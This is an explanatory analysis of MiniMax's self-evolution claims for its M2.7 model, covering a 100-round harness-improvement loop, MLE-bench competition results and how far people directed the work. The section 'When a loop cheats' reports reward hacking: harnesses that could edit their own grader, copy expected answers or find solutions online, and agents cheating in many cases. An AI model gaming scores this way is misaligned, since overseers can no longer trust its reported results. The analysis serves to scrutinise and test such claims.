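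Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and it has described the types of evidence it relied on, such as data about the requests, but hasn't published the evidence. It also doesn't name the model that MiniMax was training. Anthropic says in its post that it observed the process through to the model's launch, which suggests M2.5 or an earlier model, since M2.7 came out more than three weeks after the post. MiniMax could have reused the same data for M2.7, but neither company says it did.

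These sources make it harder to credit M2.7's abilities to its own work. If the model became better at using tools, the cause could be the research agent's changes to the training or new examples from a stronger teacher.

### Did it improve its training "on its own"?

The Decoder wrote that M2.7 had reportedly "improved its reward-based training on its own". This appears to paraphrase a passage in the launch post, where MiniMax says more narrowly that it let the model build skills "to help with reinforcement learning experiments". A skill can help with an experiment without improving the training method.

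"On its own" is also misleading. MiniMax says a researcher brings the idea and people make the critical decisions, which The Decoder reports later in the same article. The agent could debug a run without help, but someone else had chosen the project.

VentureBeat wrote that MiniMax had used M2.7 to build and optimize "its own reinforcement learning harnesses". This doesn't distinguish the research agent's harness from Forge. MiniMax doesn't say that M2.7 built Forge, and the company was already using Forge to train M2.5. VentureBeat also applied the 30% to 50% figure to M2.7's "own development workflow", although MiniMax gives it for the RL team's work. CnTechPost more accurately limited the figure to "certain research and development scenarios".

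MiniMax's own wording made these mistakes easy to make. In the launch post, MiniMax wrote that it let the model "improve its learning process and harness", but didn't explain what the learning process includes. It could mean the training method, or only the way the agent learns from its notes. On the model card, MiniMax shortened the phrase to "its own learning process" and dropped the mention of the harness. In the technical report, it went further and wrote that the model "directly intervenes in its training loop", meaning that the model debugs code and adjusts configurations. A more accurate version of The Decoder's sentence would be that M2.7 built skills for reinforcement learning experiments and changed some of their code and settings, in projects that MiniMax's researchers directed.

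## What happened in the 100 rounds, and what does the 30% gain show?

MiniMax's most specific example of self-evolution is a loop in which M2.7 revised the harness a model uses to write code. MiniMax says M2.7 ran this loop entirely on its own for over 100 rounds and improved performance on internal evaluation sets by 30%.

The harness may well have improved, but the 30% gain is hard to interpret. A loop that keeps the best-scoring version will usually show a gain, even if none of its changes helped.

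### The loop step by step

MiniMax lists six steps. M2.7 analysed failed trajectories, planned a change, modified the harness code, ran evaluations, compared the results, and decided whether to keep or revert the change. As an algorithm, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
M = the model that writes code (never changes)
H = the starting harness
D = the evaluation tasks
s = the score of M in H on D

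repeat more than 100 times:
  1. read the trajectories of the tasks that M failed
  2. plan a change
  3. H' = H with the change made to its code
  4. run M in H' on D
  5. compare the new score s' with s
  6. if s' > s:  H = H' and s = s'   (keep)
     otherwise:  leave H as it was   (revert)
```

H here includes the sampling settings, which M2.7 also changed. MiniMax doesn't give the rule for keeping a change, so "if s' > s" is only the simplest possibility.

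MiniMax also doesn't say which model M was. The launch post says that M2.7 optimized "a model's programming performance". *The MiniMax-M2 Series* concludes that M2.7 can improve "the infrastructure shaping its subsequent iterations", which suggests that M was also a version of M2.7. If M was a different model, the loop was closer to ordinary engineering than to self-improvement.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The model passes 100 of 200 programming tasks. M2.7 reads the 100 failed trajectories and finds that in 12 of them the model ran the same failing command until its time ran out. M2.7 plans a check for repeated commands and adds about 20 lines of code to the harness. If a command produces the same error three times in a row, the harness now adds a message suggesting a different approach. M2.7 reruns all 200 tasks, and the model passes 107, so M2.7 keeps the change and starts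 the next round from the new harness.

The analysis can go wrong because a trajectory shows where an attempt failed but not always why. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harness Compass* that a loop may attribute a failure to a missing tool when the cause was the model's faulty reasoning, or to the model when the cause was a badly designed tool.

A change that helps with failed tasks can also break tasks that the model used to pass. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split the total change in performance into two parts:

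total change = Z · (average change on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) · (average change on passed tasks)

Z is the share of tasks that the model failed before the change. Suppose Z is 50%, and a change lets the model pass 20% of the tasks it had failed but makes it fail 10% of those it had passed. The total gain is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points. If the loop reran only the failed tasks, it would miss the new failures and record a gain of 10 points. MiniMax doesn't say whether M2.7 ran every task in every round.

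### What M2.7 found

MiniMax reports three kinds of discovery: better sampling settings, more specific instructions for the model, and loop detection.

The *sampling settings* act on the score z that the model gives every possible token. The following formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*. Suppose the model is about to write a variable name, and the right name scores one point higher than the only plausible wrong one. The model picks the right name 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. A low temperature therefore prevents some mistakes, but it also makes a stuck model more likely to try the same idea again.

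The two penalties discourage repetition by lowering the scores of tokens the model has already used. The *frequency penalty* lowers a token's score each time it appears, while the *presence penalty* lowers it only once. Both can make prose less repetitive, but good code needs repetition. With a frequency penalty of 0.1, a variable name that has appeared 20 times loses two points, which cuts its odds relative to an unused name by a factor of about seven. The model might then use a new name for a variable that already has one.

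These settings affect each other, so it makes sense to search for a good combination. But five values for each of the three settings give 125 combinations, and testing that many makes it likely that one will do well by luck. MiniMax hasn't published the values M2.7 chose or how many combinations it tried.

MiniMax's example of a *more specific instruction* was to search other files for the same bug after fixing it in one. Suppose an online shop's code rounds refunds incorrectly in three files. The model finds one of them through a customer's complaint, fixes it and stops, so the tests for the other two still fail. With the new rule, it would search for the same faulty line elsewhere. The rule could also do harm if the model changed correct code that only looked similar.

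This example appeared in the March version of the launch post. A later version on MiniMax's website still mentions workflow guidelines but not the example. The technical report mentions only loop detection and better parameter combinations. MiniMax doesn't explain the omission.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that such rules can work. The researchers ran the same improvement loop with three models in eight programming languages, using 20 tasks per language in the loop and holding out another 50. Many of the gains came from steps the model could already do but often skipped, such as checking that its code compiled or running the relevant test before submitting. The most useful rule depended on the language. Code that didn't compile made up 70% of the detected defects in C++ but less than 10% in Go. The loop produced almost no gain for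 Python, or for GPT-5-mini in any language, because there were few such defects to correct.

The same-bug rule fits this pattern, since a model that can fix a bug can usually also search for it. The rule's benefit would depend on how often M skipped that search without it.

*Loop detection* checks whether an agent keeps repeating itself, as in the invented round above. The "loop" is the cycle in which the model acts and the harness returns a result. Stopping the repetition leaves time to try something else, but repetition is hard to define. A check for identical commands would miss an agent that makes the same mistake in slightly different words, and it might interrupt one that is sensibly checking whether a slow program has finished.

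These are all familiar engineering techniques that a programmer could have added. MiniMax doesn't say how many of the 100 or more changes M2.7 kept, or how much each contributed to the 30% gain.

### What the 30% leaves open

MiniMax doesn't say whether the 30% gain is relative or in percentage points. If the model originally passed 40% of the tasks, a relative gain of 30% would take it to 52%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would take it to 70%.

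A relative gain can sound large when the starting score is low. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatically improved harness with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The model's score on a test of command-line work rose from 11.2% to 14.6%, a relative gain of 30% but only 3.4 percentage points.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting harness. A harness with one tool and a short prompt is easier to improve than one that engineers have refined for months, and MiniMax describes its own only as "an internal scaffold". *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) compared how well five leading models improved harnesses across 111 scored runs, and found that the gains varied substantially with the task and the starting point.

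"Performance" probably means the share of tasks passed but could also include speed or cost. A harness can raise the pass rate just by using more computation. In one experiment by Xia and colleagues, a loop without safeguards produced a harness that used 3.80 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the original.

MiniMax also leaves out the number of tasks in the evaluation sets, how many times M2.7 ran each one, and whether any tasks were held out. It gives more detail about its public benchmarks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, for example, says that the SWE-bench Pro result is an average of four trials with Claude Code as the harness. But because that is a different harness, the score can't confirm that the internal one improved. Raschka is as cautious about the 30% as about the estimate of the agent's workload.

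### How luck can look like improvement

The missing details matter because choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. The following example is invented.

Suppose M2.7 makes 100 variants of a harness, and none of the changes helps or hurts. The model's true pass rate is 50% with every variant. M2.7 scores each variant once, on 200 fresh tasks.

A variant will rarely pass exactly 100 tasks. The typical size of the random error, called the standard error, is

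√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

About two thirds of the variants will score within 3.5 points of 50%. But the luckiest of 100 variants will, on average, score about 2.5 standard errors too high, passing about 59% of its tasks. M2.7 could therefore report a 9-point improvement, or a relative gain of 18%, from changes that did nothing.

If the winner is tested again on 200 held-out tasks, its expected score is 50%, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. Random error means the new score will usually fall between 43% and 57%, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

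With fewer tasks, the illusion is larger:

| Tasks per variant | Standard error | Apparent gain of the best of 100 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 18 points | 35% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 9 points | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4 points | 8% |

Under these assumptions, about 70 tasks per variant would be few enough for luck alone to produce an apparent gain of 30%.

The problem remains even though M2.7 made its changes one after another. If it kept a change only when the score beat the previous best, the final recorded score would still be the highest. Using the same tasks in every round would make comparisons less noisy, since a hard task is hard for every variant, but the changes could then fit those particular tasks.

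In a real loop, some changes probably do help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the best candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain, on average, when a loop tests several candidates on fresh tasks:

overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

- σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, which describes how widely they spread.
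- κ is how many standard deviations the best candidate lies above the average. It is about 2.5 for 100 candidates.
- h² is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences in quality.

In the invented example, there are no real differences, so h² is 0 and the overstatement is 3.5 × 2.5, or about 9 points. If the real differences between variants were instead as large as the random errors, h² would be 0.5 and σ would rise to 5 points. The best variant would appear about 12.5 points better than average, but only half of that gain would be real.

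Hu and Tang also measured the problem in practice. They had small Qwen models from Alibaba rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were better than the one they would replace. When a loop used the same 16 items in every round, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

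M2.7 is much more capable than these models and might propose better changes, but it would still face the same problem when choosing between noisy scores.

Stricter rules for accepting changes worked no better than keeping whatever scored higher. It was more useful to test the first and last versions on 64 items never used for selection. This removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

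### How much of the gain survives on new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues tested two loops on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes in Python projects. One loop was Agentic Harness Engineering, whose finished harness had also helped models from other families, and the other was the researchers' own, Harness Compass. Each loop could use 50 of the tasks, and the researchers held out the other 450. In both loops, GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks and revised the harness.

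Xia and colleagues used 120 legal tasks for their loops and held out 40 more. They also tested the finished harnesses on three other benchmarks of professional work. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the tasks throughout. The table gives the gains over the starting harness in percentage points:

| Loop | Tasks used by the loop | Held-out tasks from the same benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
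| Bug fixing, Agentic Harness Engineering | 9.0 | 3.1 | Not tested |
| Bug fixing, Harness Compass | 12.0 | 8.8 | Not tested |
| Legal work, no safeguards | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Legal work, with safeguards | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

Without safeguards, most of the gain could disappear on new tasks. Agentic Harness Engineering kept about a third of its gain on held-out bugs, and the unrestricted loop for legal work kept less than a fifth of its gain on other benchmarks. Safeguards helped considerably in both studies.

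The main safeguard in Harness Compass is a rule against changes that apply only to particular tasks. For example, the loop can't add an instruction that mentions a specific test or file. It can add a general principle, as long as it explains when the principle applies. This rule alone raised the score on held-out bugs from 51.6% to 58.4%.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the model what it had found difficult about using the harness, and let the loop use its answers. The score on the loop's 50 tasks rose from 62% to 66%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. Finally, they added a step that combines changes from two versions of the harness and removes redundant ones. The held-out score rose to 60.4%, but the score on the 50 tasks stayed at 66%, so those tasks alone would not have shown a difference between the two harnesses.

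Xia and colleagues used several safeguards together. Before starting the loop, they ran the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varied by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed changes before the loop could test them and rejected those that were specific to the benchmark. The loop made fewer changes at a time as it went on, and any change that raised costs had to raise the score too. This loop gained less on its own tasks than the unrestricted loop did, but more on everything else.

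Some harness improvements also help other models. When Zhang and colleagues used their finished harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played no part in the loop, the model's score on the held-out bugs rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness improved with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points. Repeating the whole improvement process also produced a harness that scored well above the starting point. These gains are hard to explain as luck or as a fit to one model.

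Even a real gain may not be worth the effort, because repeated attempts with the original harness sometimes work better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 89 command-line tasks with three models, using a budget of five rounds or attempts for each. When the loop had no access to test results, its final harness averaged 67.4%, slightly below the original's 68.2%. Letting the model choose the best of five attempts with the original harness gave 72.3%.

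The version of this experiment with test results is more relevant to M2.7, which ran evaluations in each round. In that version, the new harness averaged 69.7% on the first attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. Making up to five attempts and using the tests to find a successful one gave 82.0%. That comparison favours repeated attempts, since an agent at work often has no tests to help it choose among its attempts.

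The loop did much better on long games, where the model has to learn unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback. With the same budget, changing the harness for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on another set of games. Wang and colleagues ran far fewer rounds than M2.7 did, so their results don't rule out larger gains from a longer loop.

An average can also rise while results on difficult tasks get worse. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an improved harness could help an agent succeed more often on the first attempt while leaving it less able to solve harder problems. MiniMax's 30% gain could conceal a similar loss if the evaluation sets contained mostly routine programming tasks.

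### When a loop cheats

A loop can also raise its score without improving the agent's work, which is a form of *reward hacking*. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search on 30 secure-coding tasks. The original harness had a combined score of 46.7%. The reported result of the search was 100% on all three measures, but the 100% was an artefact. The paper also warns that a harness with permission to change the scoring files could edit its own grader.

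The researchers therefore give no weight to their final harness's high security score on the search tasks. They rely instead on tasks left out of the loop, where the harness scored 86.7% on familiar kinds of problem and 66.7% on unfamiliar ones.

Cheating is hard to prevent because the model revising the harness needs a lot of access. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), it can read the expected answers and scores to find out why an attempt failed, so it could copy the answers into the harness for the agent to find. To prevent this, *Evo-Bench* runs each attempt in a fresh workspace without the answers and keeps the harness fixed during the attempt. If an agent finds the benchmark's answers online, its attempt scores zero.

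*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes protected scoring in its definition of the process. A loop may change the checks an agent uses while it works, but not the final assessment.

MiniMax doesn't say whether M2.7 could edit the scoring code or see the answers. Since the company's internal harness builds its own evaluation sets, M2.7 may have helped write the tests that measured its success. There is no evidence that it cheated, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

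Optimizing a score doesn't always make cheating more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive versions of an agent on 38 held-out cases that involved writing fast code for chips. The original version cheated in 55% of cases, a later one in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. The researchers had designed their selection process with this risk in mind, but it didn't eliminate the cheating.

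### What this implies for MiniMax's figure

None of these studies tested M2.7 or its harness, and most of their loops were much shorter than MiniMax's. The gain that survived ranged from less than a fifth of the original to more than the original, so there is no standard amount by which to reduce the 30%.

The reported discoveries make it likely that some of the improvement was real. Loop detection and the same-bug rule don't depend on a particular task, so both would probably pass the test for general changes in Harness Compass. The sampling settings are more doubtful, because a search over many combinations can easily pick one that scored well on the evaluation set by chance. If most of the 30% gain came from those settings, much of it could disappear on new tasks.

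If MiniMax's evaluation sets closely resemble its engineers' daily work, a harness that helps only with that kind of work would still be valuable. But the engineers will bring it new bugs, so even then the harness should be judged by its score on tasks the loop hasn't seen.

Guaranteeing that every change M2.7 kept was a real improvement would take many new tasks. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for this that requires fresh tasks in each round. With 100 rounds, one candidate per round and 95% confidence overall, the loop would need about 1,520 new tasks per round to confirm a measured gain of 10 points, or about 152,000 in total. The rule is deliberately cautious, but it helps explain why loops usually reuse their tasks.

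Checking only the final result takes far fewer attempts. In the invented example, the loop makes 20,000 attempts, with 100 variants each tried on 200 tasks. Running the first and last harnesses on 400 held-out tasks would add only 800 attempts. With pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish a 15-point gain from no gain. MiniMax hasn't published such a comparison.

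## What did the machine-learning competitions test?

MiniMax also had M2.7 work alone on 22 machine-learning competitions, for up to 24 hours each. Unlike the 100-round loop, this test used a public benchmark and took the final score from data that was not used to choose the solution. M2.7 won medals in about two thirds of its attempts, which shows that it could train small models and keep improving them without help, but does not show whether it could improve itself.

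### The benchmark

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a set of data. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. MLE Bench Lite consists of the 22 easiest. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each of these in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. The tasks include recognizing dog breeds in photographs, predicting taxi fares in New York and detecting insults in online comments.

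In one competition, the agent has to identify the bird species singing in a recording. It receives some recordings with the answers and a test set of recordings without them. It must submit its predictions for the test set as a CSV file, a simple table in text form. The rules forbid the agent from filling in the table from its own knowledge, so it has to write code that trains a separate model to make the predictions.

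Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from part of the public data. They compare the agent's score with the human leaderboard and award the medal that the same score would have won. The thresholds depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
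| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, for example, an agent needs to reach the top 150 for bronze, the top 75 for silver and the top 13 for gold.

Tiny differences in score can decide a medal. One of the 22 competitions involves spotting cacti in aerial photographs, and 150 teams got a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that a score of 0.99996 there wins no medal, although it beats almost 88% of the teams.

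The benchmark's code repository, *MLE-Bench*, lists known faults in five of the 22 competitions. In three, the best and the median human scores are nearly the same. In a fourth, the example of a correctly formatted answer lacks some columns. In the fifth, agents must predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, but the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza. An agent that notices this can predict every answer, and the maintainers say the competition should be dropped. MiniMax hasn't published M2.7's results for each competition, so nobody outside the company can recalculate its score without the faulty ones.

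### A 24-hour run

According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, M2.7 had a single A30 graphics processor, a command line and web search. MiniMax ran each of the 22 competitions three times, for a total of 66 attempts and up to 1,584 hours of computing.

In each round, M2.7 trained a model and measured its performance on validation data, which are examples with known answers that the model hasn't trained on. M2.7 then wrote a short memory file about the round and criticized its own result to find things to try in the next round. It could use the notes and criticisms from all earlier rounds. For the final score, MiniMax took the trained model that did best on the validation data and graded it on the test set.

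MiniMax hasn't published the notes or code from these runs, but *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how another agent developed its solution to the bird competition. The agent first fed simple measurements of the sound into a set of decision trees. It then switched to a neural network already trained on audio, and later to a different one, which it trained further on the bird recordings. Finally, it adjusted the training schedule and averaged several saved versions of the network. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

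In a single sentence of the May report, MiniMax writes that it "implemented" this harness and that the harness contains no human-written code. This fits the earlier suggestion that people designed the harness and a model wrote its code. If so, people came up with the experiment's central idea, that an agent should take notes and criticize its work after every round.

It's also unclear whether M2.7 looked up solutions online, which the benchmark's rules forbid. Solutions are often available on Kaggle or GitHub. Chan and colleagues provide one tool that searches an agent's logs for violations and another that compares its code with public solutions. MiniMax doesn't say whether it used either tool or blocked the relevant websites.

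M2.7 could also have learned the solutions in training. Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by rewriting the descriptions so that the competitions were hard to recognize. Its medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%, but they warn that later models might behave differently. When Du and colleagues trained their own model on Kaggle competitions, they removed any that were also in MLE-bench. MiniMax links the M2 series' progress on this benchmark to new training data for machine-learning engineering, but its discussion of the result doesn't mention a similar check.

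### The results

For most models, MiniMax reports only the average medal rate. The medal counts below assume that every model made 66 attempts. This fits all the reported percentages if MiniMax cut off the extra decimals instead of rounding.

| Model | Average medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
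| MiniMax M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6% | 44 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% | 34 |

M2.7's best run won 15 medals in 22 competitions (9 gold, 5 silver and 1 bronze). The other two runs therefore won 29 between them. If "best" means the most medals, they must have won 15 and 14, so all three runs won nearly the same number.

M2.7 won ten more medals than M2.5, or about three more per run, which is too large a difference to dismiss as luck. The gap between M2.7 and GPT-5.4 is only one medal per run. With so few competitions, a slightly different selection could easily have changed which of the two ranked higher.

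In the launch post, MiniMax called M2.7's result "second only to" those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table in the May report also includes Sonnet 4.6, which did better than GPT-5.4, so three models were ahead of M2.7, and it tied for last among the five newest models in the table. MiniMax may not have tested Sonnet on this benchmark by March, but it did compare M2.7 with Sonnet on other tests in the launch post.

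MiniMax says that all models used the same harness on tests of this kind unless it noted otherwise. That makes the comparison fairer, but a different harness might have changed the ranking. For example, the leaderboard in the *MLE-Bench* repository includes MLEvolve, a specialized harness that won medals in 80.3% of attempts with the older Gemini 3 Pro, despite having only 12 hours per competition. The hardware may also have differed, so the harness may not fully explain that result.

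### Scores since then

In 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested used OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 35.9% of its attempts on the Lite competitions. By February 2026, the highest score on the leaderboard was 80.3%, excluding entries whose developers acknowledged using leaked test answers.

Later results are no higher. In October 2026, Du and colleagues reported 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.7% for the Chinese models Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, and 68.2% for MiniMax's M3. They tested M3 again in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, where it scored 54.5%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so M3's two scores differ by only three medals. In November, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen et al., 2026) reported 16 medals out of 22, or 72.7%, for a new harness with GPT-6 Sol.

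In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026) reached 19 out of 22. However, they could see the test grades between runs, and they say the figure isn't an autonomous success rate.

M2.7's 66.6% is therefore still fairly close to the scores of much newer models, but this may be due more to the benchmark than to M2.7. Du and colleagues raised a small model's score from 37.9% to 72.7% by training it for this kind of work, matching Kimi-K3. On ten tasks from scientific papers, Kimi-K3 clearly beat the published result on seven, and the small model did so on five. Ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but models with the same score on MLE Bench Lite may differ considerably on less familiar problems.

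### Did M2.7 learn from its notes?

MiniMax says M2.7's medal rate kept rising during the 24 hours and attributes this to memory and self-criticism. But the rate would probably have risen even if M2.7 had forgotten everything after each round.

Suppose that each round has a 5% chance of producing a solution good enough for a medal, whatever happened before, and that the agent always recognizes its best solution. The chance of having a medal after k rounds is

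1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

The chance of at least one success is 5% after one round, 40% after 10 and 92% after 50. The agent improves its result by trying more often, without learning anything.

Chan and colleagues measured this effect on the full benchmark. With one attempt per competition, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions. With eight separate attempts, at least one won a medal in 34.1%. (That is a best case, since an agent without access to the test results might not pick the winning attempt.)

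Some models also take hours to train, so an agent can't win certain medals early in a run. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that another agent had won medals in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end. The paper cautions that this rise doesn't show which part of the system caused it.

To find out whether the notes helped, MiniMax would have to run M2.7 without them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing at least three versions of an agent: one with the written memory, one without it, and one that reads the raw records of its earlier work. A fourth would be useful here, because M2.7 may have carried over its code as well as its notes:

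| Version | What each new round starts with |
|---|---|
| Fresh start | Only the task |
| Code only | The task and the best code so far |
| Raw records | The task, the best code and the full logs of earlier rounds |
| Written memory | The task, the best code, the memory files and the self-criticisms |

Each version would need the same model, hardware, time limit and rule for choosing the final solution. If fresh starts won as many medals as written memory, the rise would come from more attempts. If the code-only version did as well as written memory, M2.7 would be benefiting from its earlier code but not from its notes. Comparing written memory with the raw records would show whether summarizing the lessons is better than keeping everything.

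MiniMax has published results only for written memory, but other researchers have made similar comparisons. The closest is in Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé's *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026). They gave GLM 5.2 a total of 24 hours for each of 29 MLE-bench competitions, a harder selection than Lite. In one version, every attempt started from scratch. In three others, the agent built on an earlier attempt and could read its description of that solution.

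None of the four was significantly better than the others. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, where a percentile is the share of human teams the agent beat. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −1.4 to 6.6, so the true difference could be zero. Fresh starts did well early and then slowed down, which suggests building on earlier work may matter more in long runs.

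A simpler arrangement won more medals than any of these four. The agent worked in one continuous session and decided for itself when to try something new and when to refine what it had. It could see its earlier work without a separate system of rounds and notes.

Tam and colleagues compared different kinds of memory over 100 rounds on ten competitions. Their basic agent could see only its most recent attempts. A better version also kept a short summary of every earlier attempt and could reopen any of them in full. This is fairly similar to M2.7's chain of memory files. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 is a submission that does nothing and 100 is the threshold for a gold medal:

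| Model | Recent attempts only | Summary of every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93.2 | 94.7 |

The summaries helped all three models, but the one with the lowest score gained the most. M2.7 is older than the two GPT-6 models, so it may have benefited more than they did. Since even the basic agent had some memory, these results don't show how an agent with no memory would do.

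Memory can matter much more on other kinds of problems. *LabBook* (2026) tested an agent on mathematical and planning puzzles for 30 rounds. On one geometry problem, the full system scored 0.945, while independent attempts scored about 0.633. Without its persistent memory, the system scored 0.887, so most of the advantage came from its other parts. In a longer run, the agent retrieved a program from round 33 and used it to set a new record in round 77. A log of M2.7 doing something similar would be good evidence that it used its memory, but not of how many medals the memory added.

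On this evidence, M2.7's notes probably helped somewhat, but much of the rise could have come from extra attempts and longer training.

### From competitions to self-evolution

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls the competition result "the most direct evidence" for M2.7's capacity for self-evolution. It adds that M2.7 was willing to debug its own "training scaffold", presumably the code that trained the small models. M2.7's own weights stayed the same throughout. The paper describes the memory as short-term and doesn't say whether notes from one competition were available in the next.

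The result is still relevant to self-evolution, because improving a large model requires some of the same skills. Chan and colleagues mention preparing data, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs poorly. The research agent did similar work for MiniMax's RL team.

Du and colleagues found that these skills can carry over to improving a harness. They tested their small model before and after training it for machine-learning work. Each version revised the harness in which GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved competition maths problems. On problems that neither version had used to make its revisions, GPT-4.1 nano scored 20.0% with the original harness, 23.3% with the one revised before training and 43.7% with the one revised after. The task is close to what M2.7 did in its 100 rounds, so a model that is good at the competitions may also be good at revising harnesses.

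Kaggle competitions leave out much of what makes research difficult, because they supply a clear question, clean data and a fixed way to measure success. Chan and colleagues point out that in real AI research, working out what data to use and what to measure is often part of the problem. The competitions therefore didn't test whether M2.7 could choose a worthwhile question or recognize when a better score didn't mean a better model.

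Experiments on a large model are also far more expensive than those in the competitions. MiniMax says M2.7 went through hundreds of rounds in the competitions, which is possible when the models are small enough to train on one chip. A team can't repeat a large reinforcement learning run hundreds of times and keep the best result. If M2.7 won its medals mainly by trying many things, that strategy would be much less useful for training its successors. If it won them by learning from each failure, that skill would be more valuable in training its successors than it was in the competitions.

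## How much did people still direct?

In all three of MiniMax's accounts, people chose what M2.7 would work on. After that, the model had the most freedom in the 100-round loop and the competitions, neither of which changed its weights. It had the least in the RL team's daily work, where a mistake could affect the weights of a later model.

### Who decided what

The table lists nine decisions in roughly the order in which they come up. "Unclear" means that MiniMax hasn't said who made the decision.

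| Decision | Daily RL work | 100-round loop | Competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Researchers | MiniMax's staff | MiniMax's staff |
| Proposing an experiment | A researcher, in discussion with the agent | M2.7 | M2.7 |
| Approving the plan | People led the planning, but final approval is unclear | M2.7 | M2.7 |
| Launching | The agent | M2.7 | M2.7 |
| Debugging | The agent | M2.7 | M2.7 |
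| Merging code | The agent submitted it, but who accepted it is unclear | M2.7 edited the harness itself | No shared code |
| Keeping or reverting a change | Unclear | M2.7 | M2.7 during the run, MiniMax's scoring rule at the end |
| Starting the next major iteration | People, after a review | M2.7 started each round, but who ended the loop is unclear | M2.7, until the 24 hours ran out |
| Releasing the model | Unclear, but presumably management | No release | No release |

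The principle that humans steer while models build describes the daily work fairly well. Researchers do most of the steering at the start and end of an experiment. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes "human-led experiment planning", after which M2.7 works autonomously. Researchers then review what it produced and decide on the next steps. They can also guide the agent by chat along the way.

In MiniMax's diagram of the workflow, green marks the phases that the agent runs alone and orange marks those it shares with people. The Decoder describes the diagram without matching the colours to the five stages, but the technical report suggests that planning and review are orange and that much of the development and analysis is green. No colour marks work that people do alone, so the agent apparently has some part even in the stages that people lead.

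MiniMax says that human review triggers major iterations, while the agent may continue "bounded analysis" between reviews. Suppose that, in the invented experiment on easy bugs, the model trained without them does better on the held-out set. The agent could then check whether the gain appears in every programming language, but a researcher would decide whether to leave easy bugs out of the next large training run.

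MiniMax doesn't define "major" or "bounded". The bound could be a limit on hours or chips, or a list of permitted actions. The agent also debugs code and adjusts configurations during its autonomous phase, so with a loose bound it could change an experiment several times before anyone looked at it.

It's also unclear how much the agent's code was checked. MiniMax says in its launch post that the agent automatically triggers merge requests. A merge request usually waits for a colleague's approval, but a team can let software accept it as soon as the tests pass. In the parser example, that choice would determine whether a person ever looked at the line of code that scores every attempt.

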